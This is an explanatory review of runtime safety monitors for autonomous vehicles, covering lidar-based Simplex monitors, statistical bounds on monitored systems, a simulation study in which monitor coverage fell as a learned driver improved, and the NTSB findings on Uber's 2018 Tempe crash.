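Using learned lane information needs a separate argument. Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a network of functions, with an arrow wherever one function depends on another. They then classify each learned function by how it relates to the learned obstacle detector that the monitor guards.

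An upstream function is one whose output the obstacle detector uses, such as a program that prepares the sensor data. The monitor may not use an upstream function, because one fault could then make the detector miss an obstacle and mislead the monitor at the same time. A downstream function, such as the route planner, uses the obstacle detector's output. The design also bars the monitor from using downstream functions, because that would create a loop that the proof does not cover. An independent function neither supplies data to the obstacle detector nor uses its output, directly or through other functions. Lane detection is independent because it does not use the list of obstacles, and the obstacle detector does not use the lanes.

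By the second theorem, a fault in the learned obstacle detector still cannot cause a system failure if lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues compare assuming correct lane detection with assuming that the brakes work. A car that misjudges its lane may drift into oncoming traffic whether or not the monitor uses the lane estimate, so safe driving already depends on that estimate being correct.

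The comparison with brakes is generous, since manufacturers develop brakes to a high integrity level and lane detection here is an output of a neural network. The paper's own formulas also show a cost when both functions fail. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane error causes a failure directly, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does so without a monitor, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the monitor. If both faults are present, the chances of failure are:

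| Design | Chance of failure | With f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8, f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 90% |
| *Perception Simplex* | f₁ | 50% |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 70% |

The values in the last column are invented. The newer monitor is riskier if the network misses a parked lorry and also misplaces the lane markings by 3 metres. The older monitor would still brake for the lorry and prevent a crash, but the newer one may place the lorry in the next lane and only release the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues say that this adds no new failure modes, because neither design guarantees anything when lane detection is wrong, but that is true only of the formal guarantee.

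How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together, which the theorem does not cover. "Independent" means only that neither function uses the other's output, and in the paper's example both use the same sensor inputs. Suppose each function fails in one scene out of 10,000. If the failures were statistically independent, both functions would fail in the same scene once in 100 million. But if low sun always disables both and causes a tenth of each function's failures, they will fail together about once in 100,000 scenes.

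### Results against the predecessor

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane information in CARLA, a driving simulator. The learned driver was TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera and lidar data into steering and braking commands. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. The monitor braked for obstacles in the car's own lane, released the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignored the rest. Each system drove ten times with the obstacle in its own lane and ten times with it close by in the next lane.

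| System | Own lane: crashes | Own lane: routes completed | Next lane: routes completed | Next lane: average time when completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| *Perception Simplex* | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| *Synergistic Simplex*, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

None of the cars crashed when the obstacle was in the next lane, even without a monitor, so that test measures how false alarms affect driving. The older monitor stopped the car in nine out of ten runs, and the newer monitor stopped it in three. With so few runs, the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Even the newer monitor made successful trips take nearly 50% longer.

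TransFuser++ cannot accept constraints from a monitor, so the researchers tested the second proposal in a different simulator, nuPlan, with a different driving program. That program completed the route in 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, by changing lanes before the monitor had to brake. Sending constraints can therefore avoid some emergency stops if the planner reacts early enough. The complete design, in which information flows both ways, has not yet run in a car or simulation.

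### Fog, moving obstacles and sensor faults

The CARLA tests took place in clear daylight with no other traffic. Bad weather violates the first condition of the lidar guarantee, because water and dust in the air weaken the beams or reflect them early. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze reduces a lidar's range by a factor of 10 and dense fog by a factor of 100. In haze, the simulated lidar's 100-metre range would fall to 10 metres, and the speed limit to about 12 metres per second (44 km/h). In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre, but the lowest beam reaches the ground only after 3.9 metres, so the lidar would not detect the road and no speed would be provably safe.

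A car could respond to poor visibility by slowing down or refusing to drive, but it would first have to measure visibility correctly, and the proof takes this measurement as given. Rain also reduces grip, so detection range and braking rate can fall together. Early reflections from raindrops or dust may look like obstacles and cause unnecessary braking.

Moving obstacles are a larger gap, because both designs guarantee safety only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car. Suppose the car in the published example is travelling at its limit of 17.7 metres per second when it detects a cyclist 21.2 metres away, riding towards it at 5 metres per second. The car needs 2.4 seconds to stop, and the cyclist covers 12 metres in that time, so they collide. The car could stop in time only if it were travelling below about 13.4 metres per second. A cyclist who comes out from behind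 a parked van is even harder to avoid, because lidar cannot measure through the van.

Bansal and colleagues point out that the guarantee still applies on motorways, where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. This is reasonable for a queue that the car approaches from a distance. It does not cover a slower vehicle that cuts in a few metres ahead, because the car may already have too little room to stop.

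They also assume that no sensor fails and leave sensor faults to other methods. The car needs those methods because a failed lidar reports no obstacles, and a monitor that treated this as an empty road would never brake. The Autonomous Platform Demonstrator's monitor avoided a similar problem by treating missing messages as a reason to stop. A partial fault, such as dirt that weakens some beams, is harder to detect. TransFuser++ also uses lidar, so if it shares one with the monitor, a single fault could affect both.

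*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of backup plans for driverless cars, describes the same general difficulty. Engineers can state a safety rule formally, but it is hard to build a mechanism that still enforces it when perception is noisy, sensor data arrives late and people act unpredictably.

### Unfamiliar inputs and low confidence

Many researchers monitor the neural network instead of building a second obstacle detector. An out-of-distribution detector checks whether the current image resembles the training data. Other monitors check for low confidence or inconsistencies in the network's output. These methods can work with a camera alone and may detect problems, such as glare, that a lidar monitor does not check for.

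The main weakness is that unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of danger. Ferreira and colleagues stress that a network can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. A pedestrian detector trained in summer may or may not recognise people in winter coats. Confidence scores are unreliable too, because networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

Early results were poor. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets with new kinds of object, noise, anomalies, shifted conditions and deliberate attacks. The monitors were no more accurate than one that made random decisions.

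*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a more recent monitor that did much better. It applies timed rules to an object detector's confidence and consistency. In one test, glare made the detector miss a clearly visible pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised a warning because someone so close could not have vanished. It caught 29 of 31 such silent failures (93.5%) and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary driving scenarios.

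These results are encouraging, but the sample is small. With 31 failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%. Even with no false alarms in 100 scenarios, the true rate could be as high as 3 in every 100. The developers traced missed failures partly to gaps in the rules, which concentrated on confidence and consistency. A rule about vanishing pedestrians also cannot help with a person the network never detected, because the system never had a track of that person.

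The share of errors a monitor catches does not show how it affects the whole system. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes a missed object from a miss that leads to a collision. It measures the safety that a monitor adds and counts unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability. Both measures matter because a monitor that rejected every image would remove the hazard but make the system unusable.

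Even an excellent score on such tests gives only statistical protection. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that existing methods cannot provide provable guarantees for learned components, and propose aiming for statistical ones. They define a network's error rate as the total probability of all the inputs it gets wrong. The same calculation applies to a network with a monitor. Suppose the pair fails in 10% of snowy scenes and 0.01% of others. If snow makes up 1% of driving, the overall failure rate is 0.11%. If it makes up 20%, the rate rises to 2%, although neither the network nor the monitor has changed. The rate also depends on which mistakes the network makes, so a figure measured with one network may not hold for another.

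The lidar guarantee, by contrast, covers every obstacle that meets its conditions, including kinds that nobody has tested, and it does not change when developers retrain the network. Engineers still need statistics to estimate how often the conditions hold on real roads. But while nobody can list the images on which a confidence monitor will fail, the lidar conditions are specific enough to act on. A company can forbid driving in fog, for example, or buy a finer lidar.

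The two kinds of monitor can also work together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats unfamiliar-input detection as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the surroundings, the data flow and the model's outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting a learned safety system between the driving software and a conventional emergency brake. If the driving software decides to drive over a cardboard box, the emergency brake will treat the box as an unknown obstruction and stop the car abruptly. A learned safety system with its own perception could have changed lanes earlier as a precaution. It would need to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers and other drivers to accept, but it would not need to be reliable enough to guarantee safety.

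## A simulated car whose monitor got worse as its driver improved

If a learned driver creates dangerous situations at a rate *h*, and its monitor has coverage *c*, the car should crash at the rate

accident rate = h × (1 − c)

This calculation seemed to make a target of one accident per billion hours testable. Engineers would measure *h* and *c* separately, and after retraining the driver they would need to remeasure only *h*.

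Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution illusory. The arithmetic is correct, but *c* depends on both the monitor and which dangerous situations the driver creates.

### Why coverage depends on the driver

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, had already worked out the theory for any program that checks another. In a given situation, the checker either catches a particular mistake or misses it. Coverage is the average of these outcomes, weighted by how often the checked program makes each mistake. Checking a different program changes the weights, so the same checker's coverage could in principle be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

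In the following invented example, the monitor misses 1 in 20 hazards involving a parked vehicle and half of those in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The figures are per million kilometres.

| Hazard | Old driver: hazards | Old driver: crashes | New driver: hazards | New driver: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked vehicle | 80 | 4 | 20 | 1 |
| Pedestrian behind a van | 20 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
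| Total | 100 | 14 | 50 | 16 |

Training halved the number of hazards, but crashes rose from 14 to 16 because the monitor's coverage fell from 86% to 68%. An engineer who reused the old coverage figure would have predicted 7 crashes.

Coverage can fall while the car becomes safer. If the new driver had still created 20 pedestrian hazards, crashes would have fallen to 11, even though coverage would have dropped to about 73%. The car became less safe because the driver also got into more situations that the monitor handles badly, perhaps by learning to pass parked vans faster. According to Popov and Strigini, an improvement to the program is certain to help only if it fixes failures in some situations and causes no new ones. A programmer who corrects one line of ordinary code can sometimes argue that the change meets this condition, but developers who retrain a network cannot.

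The weights also matter when engineers stage hazards to measure coverage. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of hazards on open roads and 50% at junctions, and the car spends 90% of its driving time on open roads and the rest at junctions. Weighting by driving time gives a coverage of 94%. But if the driver makes 80% of its mistakes at junctions, the true coverage is about 60%.

Fault injection has a similar weakness. Popov and Strigini accept the method for computer faults caused by cosmic rays, because a stronger beam with the same mix of radiation produces the same kinds of fault more often. They know of no comparable argument for design faults, since the errors that testers insert may be unlike the ones a program makes. Bansal and colleagues deleted a vehicle from a detector's output and showed that their monitor could handle that fault, but such a test cannot measure the monitor's coverage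 of the detector's own mistakes.

### Five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues looked for the effect in an end-to-end network that was actually learning. They trained it to drive in the CARLA simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward for good driving. They saved the network at five stages of training, C1 to C5.

The monitor was a conventional program that stayed the same throughout. It had its own lidar, a sensor the driver did not use. It compared successive scans to track objects and estimate their relative speed, and called for emergency braking when an object was too close for the car to stop normally.

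Each of the five drivers attempted 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both. A trip ended at its destination or at the first crash.

To test whether the monitor could prevent a crash, Terrosi and colleagues recorded the driver's commands and replayed them. They did not simply repeat the trip with the monitor switched on, because an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. Until two seconds before the crash, the monitor could only log its alerts, which counted as false alarms. In the last two seconds, it could also brake. They chose this interval to leave enough time for detection and braking at the car's top speed of 50 km/h. Coverage was the share of the driver's crashes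 that the monitor prevented.

These are the results in the lightest traffic:

| Driver | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Progress was uneven, and C3 was a worse driver than C2. By the last stage, the driver alone crashed less than a third as often as at the first, but the monitor prevented a much smaller share of its crashes. The two best drivers, C2 and C5, compare as follows at all four levels of traffic:

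| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with the monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

C5 was a safer driver than C2 at every level, but with the monitor added, the car crashed more often with C5 than with C2 at every level. The average rate rose from 0.154 crashes per kilometre with C2 to 0.174 with C5. Using the monitor coverage measured for C2 to predict the rate for C5 would have given 0.107, which is 39% too low.

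With twice the pedestrians, the driver's own rate also fell between C3 and C4, from 0.68 to 0.64, but the car's rose from 0.204 to 0.218. With twice the vehicles, C4 was a slightly worse driver than C3, but the car was slightly safer with C4.

Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. Each driver made 600 trips at each level of traffic, with at most one crash per trip, so each coverage figure is based on at most 600 crashes. Even so, the drop in coverage between C2 and C5 is probably too large to be due to chance. The increases in the car's crash rate are less certain. The increase in the lightest traffic could be due to rounding, and none of the four would be convincing alone, but chance is unlikely to explain them all.

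### Immature drivers and harmless false alarms

Even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in the lightest traffic. Terrosi and colleagues used such poor drivers so that they could count many crashes, and they do not expect the numbers to apply to real cars. They present the experiment as proof that the effect can occur, so a safety argument cannot just assume that it won't. One training run with five saved stages cannot show how common the effect is. A mature driver might improve more evenly, or most of its few remaining mistakes might be ones that the monitor also misses.

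The experiment also left out harm from false alarms. In the replays, the monitor could only prevent crashes, so it was bound to make every driver look safer. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps in which the car was safe. At ten steps a second, this averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, although many probably came in bursts. On a real road, braking each time would make the car almost unusable and rear-end crashes more likely.

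If false alarms are included, training could also make the car less safe by teaching the driver bold manoeuvres that it could complete safely but that would make the monitor brake hard. Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether training the driver to avoid the monitor's alerts would further reduce the monitor's coverage. This seems plausible, because the driver would learn to avoid the hazards that the monitor can detect but get no extra signal about the others.

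### A monitor that may be perfect

The experiment seems to rule out multiplying a figure for the driver by the share of hazards the monitor misses. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, justify multiplying instead by the probability that the monitor has any fault at all, which is the calculation behind Rushby's "possibly perfect" monitor.

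The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail on no more than one in a thousand demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The second system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design had no faults.

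Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Perfect means that it will never fail, however long it operates. Littlewood and Rushby leave random hardware failures aside. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple system is perfect, the pair cannot fail. A failure therefore requires the complex system to fail and the simple one to be imperfect.
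2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple system, namely that it fails every time the complex one does.
3. The simple system either has a fault or does not, whatever demand comes next. If both probabilities are known, a failure of the complex system on one demand therefore does not make a fault in the simple one any more likely.

Together these give

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The failure probabilities of two ordinary fallible systems cannot simply be multiplied, because some demands are harder than others and both systems may fail on them. If each system fails on one demand in a thousand, and both fail on the same ones, they fail together once in a thousand demands, rather than the once in a million that multiplication would give. Littlewood and Rushby already assume this worst case in the second step, so they do not need the failures to be independent.

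Some causes, such as a mistake in the shared safety requirements, can still affect both systems. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* for these, so the total is about *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B. If *p*_A is one in a thousand, *p*_B is one in a hundred and *C* is one in 100,000, the pair fails on at most about two demands in 100,000. If engineers improved both systems to one in 10,000, the product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of *C*.

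The evidence for a small *p*_B comes from simple design, formal proof and tests without failures. A single failure in the final tests invalidates the claim, and the engineers then have to replace the simple system. A *p*_B of 1% means there is a 99% chance that the design never fails and a 1% chance that every car in the fleet has the same fault, not that each monitor misses one hazard in a hundred.

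### Monitors that intervene wrongly

In a car or an aircraft, the complex system operates continuously and the monitor watches it. Littlewood and Rushby therefore replace *p*_A with the rate at which the complex system violates a safety requirement, and add the failure rate of any sensors or other parts that the system and the monitor share.

Littlewood and Rushby calculate the rate of wrong interventions separately. It is at most the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, multiplied by how often an imperfect one would intervene wrongly, again plus the effect of shared parts. This formula leaves out the quality of the complex system, because only the monitor can raise a false alarm. When a wrong intervention is dangerous, they suggest that the probability of imperfection may have to be as low as one in a million. One in a thousand may be enough if tests also show that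 even an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene wrongly. The total risk is the sum of the two failure rates, each multiplied by the loss that kind of failure causes.

One example is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the main instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor had followed its specification, which did not allow for a stall.

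A missed hazard can have the same kind of cause. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of these was still generating correct commands for the pumps but could not transmit them. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor should have checked how the fuel was distributed, which was more directly tied to safety and would have revealed the problem much earlier.

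### Perfect with respect to which hazards?

Littlewood and Rushby would measure how well a monitored rule matches the real danger as a reliability, separate from the monitor's perfection. A program either follows its rule in every case or does not, but the rule may match the danger well in some cases and badly in others. The experiment found that, in a car, this reliability depends on which dangers the driver creates.

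Popov and Strigini make a related distinction between complete checkers, which are specified to catch every error, and partial ones, which are specified to catch only some. A partial checker misses some errors even if its code is flawless, while a complete one misses an error only if its programmers made a mistake. A car monitor is almost always partial with respect to the goal of avoiding crashes.

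The monitor in the experiment missed at least 24% of the driver's crashes at every stage, so it was certainly imperfect with respect to that goal. This makes *p*_B equal to 1 and the bound equal to the driver's own crash rate. In the lightest traffic, that rate fell from 0.50 per kilometre for C2 to 0.29 for C5, while the car's actual rate rose slightly from 0.120 to 0.125. Both actual rates are below their bounds, so the two pieces of work do not conflict, but a fall in the bound does not guarantee a safer car.

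The bound becomes more useful if engineers separate the hazards that the monitor's specification covers from those it does not:

accident rate ≤ h_covered × p_B + h_uncovered

Suppose engineers give the invented car a better monitor. Its specification covers all parked vehicles but no pedestrians who step out from behind vans, and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect. The old driver's bound is 80 × 0.01 + 20, or 20.8 crashes per million kilometres. The new driver's is 20 × 0.01 + 30, or 30.2. Almost all the risk comes from the second term, which a more careful proof of the monitor's code would not reduce. To reduce it, engineers would have to extend the specification or keep the car away from places where pedestrians step out. For the lidar monitor of Bansal and colleagues, the second term includes the risk from oncoming cyclists and obstacles in fog.

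A monitor can protect against any driver if it covers every hazard and checks each command before the car carries it out. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) tested such a monitor, which they call a shield, on a simulated vehicle among ten stationary obstacles. The shield replaced any unsafe command with the nearest safe one. It kept the distance to each obstacle above the braking distance *mv*²/(2*F*), where *m* is the vehicle's mass, *v* its speed towards the obstacle and *F* its braking force.

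Stolz and colleagues then changed the vehicle without updating the shield's description of it. Halving the braking force, for example, doubles the braking distance. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Once the shield had the correct values, the collisions stopped for all five learned drivers, without retraining. The shield's guarantee therefore depended on an accurate description of the vehicle, not on the driver. This was possible because the obstacles did not move and the shield had their exact positions, which a monitor on a real road would have to get from its sensors.

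### Later refinements of the bound

In practice, nobody knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If the complex system fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) derived bounds that hold whatever the link. The assessor can multiply the two claimed failure probabilities and add the doubts about each claim. With 95% confidence that *p*_A is below one in 10,000 and 90% confidence that *p*_B is too, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

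The remaining 15% matters if the assessor needs an average failure probability instead of a confidence level. In one example, an assessor is 95% confident that *p*_A is below one in 100,000 and 95% confident that *p*_B is below one in a hundred. The worst-case average is still about 5%, because both doubts could be about the same disastrous case. If the assessor is also certain that *p*_A is no worse than one in a thousand and *p*_B no worse than one in ten, the average falls to about one in 100,000. Most of the improvement comes from ruling out the extreme cases, which requires separate evidence.

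Testing gives surprisingly little support to a claim of perfection, because a program that fails once in a billion demands will pass the same tests as a perfect one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore require only that the simple system be "quasi-perfect", with a failure probability below some very small *ε*. If *p*_B is now the probability that it is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

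P(both fail) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

If *ε* is one in ten million, *p*_A is one in 100,000 and *p*_B is one in a hundred, the result is about two in ten million. Tests can increase confidence in quasi-perfection, but it may take a great many. In one illustrative calculation, 100,000 tests without a failure lowered the upper limit on *p*_B only from 78% to 74%, while ten million lowered it to about 0.01%.

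The refinement has a drawback for a learned driver, because a quasi-perfect monitor's probability of failure is below *ε* for a particular mix of demands, whereas a perfect monitor never fails on the hazards it covers, whatever their mix. Changing the main protection system in a nuclear power station does not alter the demands, because they come from the reactor. But in a car the driver creates the demands, so a retrained driver may create more of the rare ones on which the monitor fails. Engineers would then have to justify *ε* again.

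### Revalidating the pair after retraining

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the driver and monitor together, with numbers, after every change to the driver. They acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing the two separately.

Measuring the new coverage on the road would remove the advantage of the original formula. At one hazard per million hours, collecting the 3,000 hazards needed to demonstrate a miss rate of one in a thousand would take as long as demonstrating the car's accident rate directly. Simulation can produce hazards much faster, but the simulated hazards have to resemble the new driver's mistakes on real roads.

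An easier first check is to run the old and new drivers through the same simulated trips and look for hazards that only the new one creates. If the monitor handles all of them, the developers have some evidence against the effect that Terrosi and colleagues found, but only for situations the simulation includes.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) separates the safety that a monitor adds from the hazard that remains. Measured in crashes per kilometre in the lightest traffic, the safety added by the monitor in the experiment fell from 0.38 for C2 to about 0.17 for C5. Such a fall can be a good sign, because a better driver needs less help. The remaining hazard, however, should not increase after an update, and here it rose slightly, from 0.120 to 0.125.

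Fewer interventions alone are not evidence of improvement. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising a monitor's alarm threshold just to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. It recommends jointly checking detection errors, response delays and recovery ability whenever the driver, monitor or backup changes. The monitor can also become outdated while the driver stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists ageing sensors and a changing environment among the possible causes.

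Statisticians are looking for ways to reuse evidence from before a change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that do this for vehicles whose software changes. Some of these extensions assume that the change is an improvement. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses the belief that a car will be no less safe in a new setting than in the old one. Earlier driving then raises confidence, but only up to a limit. The method does not yet cover software updates.

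If engineers extend the belief that a system is "no worse than before" to updates, it will have to cover the whole car, because between C2 and C5 the car got worse even though its driver did not.

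## Two robotaxi crashes: a disconnected safety brake and a harmful safe response

Terrosi and colleagues credited their monitor with every crash that its braking prevented. In a real car, a monitor helps only if it is connected and its response makes people safer. Investigations of two crashes each describe a case where one of these conditions was not met. Uber had disabled the factory-fitted emergency braking on a test car that crashed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi worsened a pedestrian's injuries during a manoeuvre meant to bring the car to safety.

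### Tempe: 5.6 seconds of changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 44 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat. It hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

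| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
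| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm, plan to slow gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, it predicted that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Each time the woman's classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It could predict that someone would cross the road outside a crosswalk only after tracking that person continuously as a pedestrian. A program that kept her positions and did not use her classification could have calculated that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

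Uber later changed the software to keep these positions. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the new version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and braked in time.

### A second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. This delay was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but the software did not warn the operator that the delay had begun.

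After that second, if the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could not, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

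The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the suppression began. Even if it had started braking at once, with the braking increasing at the permitted rate, it would still have reached that point at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression, let braking increase four times as fast and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. By the same calculation, all three changes together would have cut the speed at that point to a little over 20 mph. They would also have given the woman slightly longer to walk clear.

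### The brake that Uber disabled

The Volvo had a built-in system, City Safety, that warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes automatically. It was active when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one.

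Volvo simulated the crash with City Safety switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk past, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

City Safety would therefore have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. Apart from the earlier warning, its main advantage was that it would have braked without Uber's one-second delay.

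The simulation was probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a woman walking in a straight line at a constant speed. According to the NTSB, City Safety could detect and brake for pedestrians when the car was travelling at up to 43 mph, and could slow it by up to 28 mph, so a car travelling at 43 mph would still be moving at 15 mph or more. A track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research is better evidence, because it used a real car at the correct speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that disabling the system without fully replacing what it did had removed a layer of protection.

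This is good evidence that a separate braking system can catch a mistake by the driving software, but one crash is not enough to estimate how often it would. City Safety had to use a radar and a camera to recognise the woman, so it was not simple enough for engineers to verify completely. A monitor like *Perception Simplex*, which leaves decisions about reported obstacles to the driving software, might not have braked, since Uber's software had reported an object throughout.

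The two systems had separate sensors but were also not fully independent, because they shared radio frequencies and a brake. The Autonomous Platform Demonstrator avoided conflicts over the brake because any input could apply it and none could override another. Uber and Volvo solved both problems within nine months by changing the frequencies of Uber's radars and agreeing when each system had priority. City Safety stayed on when Uber resumed testing in December 2018.

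Uber had relied on the operator as its main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures and oversight as contributing factors.

But the NTSB also cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and detect failures less well when failures are rare. A human monitor may therefore catch a smaller share of failures as the driving software improves, even if the software still makes the same kinds of mistake. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second operator in each car.

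### The cost of false alarms

Uber said it had suppressed braking because false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking, but hard braking for no visible reason makes rear-end crashes more likely.

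The following example uses invented numbers. In a million miles, the driving software fails to brake for ten people. A monitor that brakes immediately prevents nine of these collisions, but one in 100 unnecessary emergency stops causes a rear-end crash. Waiting one second before braking eliminates 95% of the unnecessary stops but leaves enough time to prevent only two of the ten collisions.

| Monitor | Unnecessary stops | Rear-end crashes | People hit |
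|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| One false alarm per 100 miles | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| One false alarm per 1,000 miles | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| One false alarm per 1,000 miles, with a one-second wait | 50 | 0.5 | 8 |
| One false alarm per 10,000 miles | 100 | 1 | 1 |

With one false alarm per 1,000 miles, the wait reduces total crashes from 11 to 8.5. But if hitting a person is 20 times as harmful as a rear-end crash, the wait increases total harm from 30 units to about 160.

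By the same measure, even a monitor that raises one false alarm per 100 miles does less harm than no monitor, at 120 units compared with 200. But a company would probably not tolerate that many false alarms. Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, and if each drove 200 miles a day, the fleet would make 80 unnecessary emergency stops a day. Someone would soon switch the monitor off.

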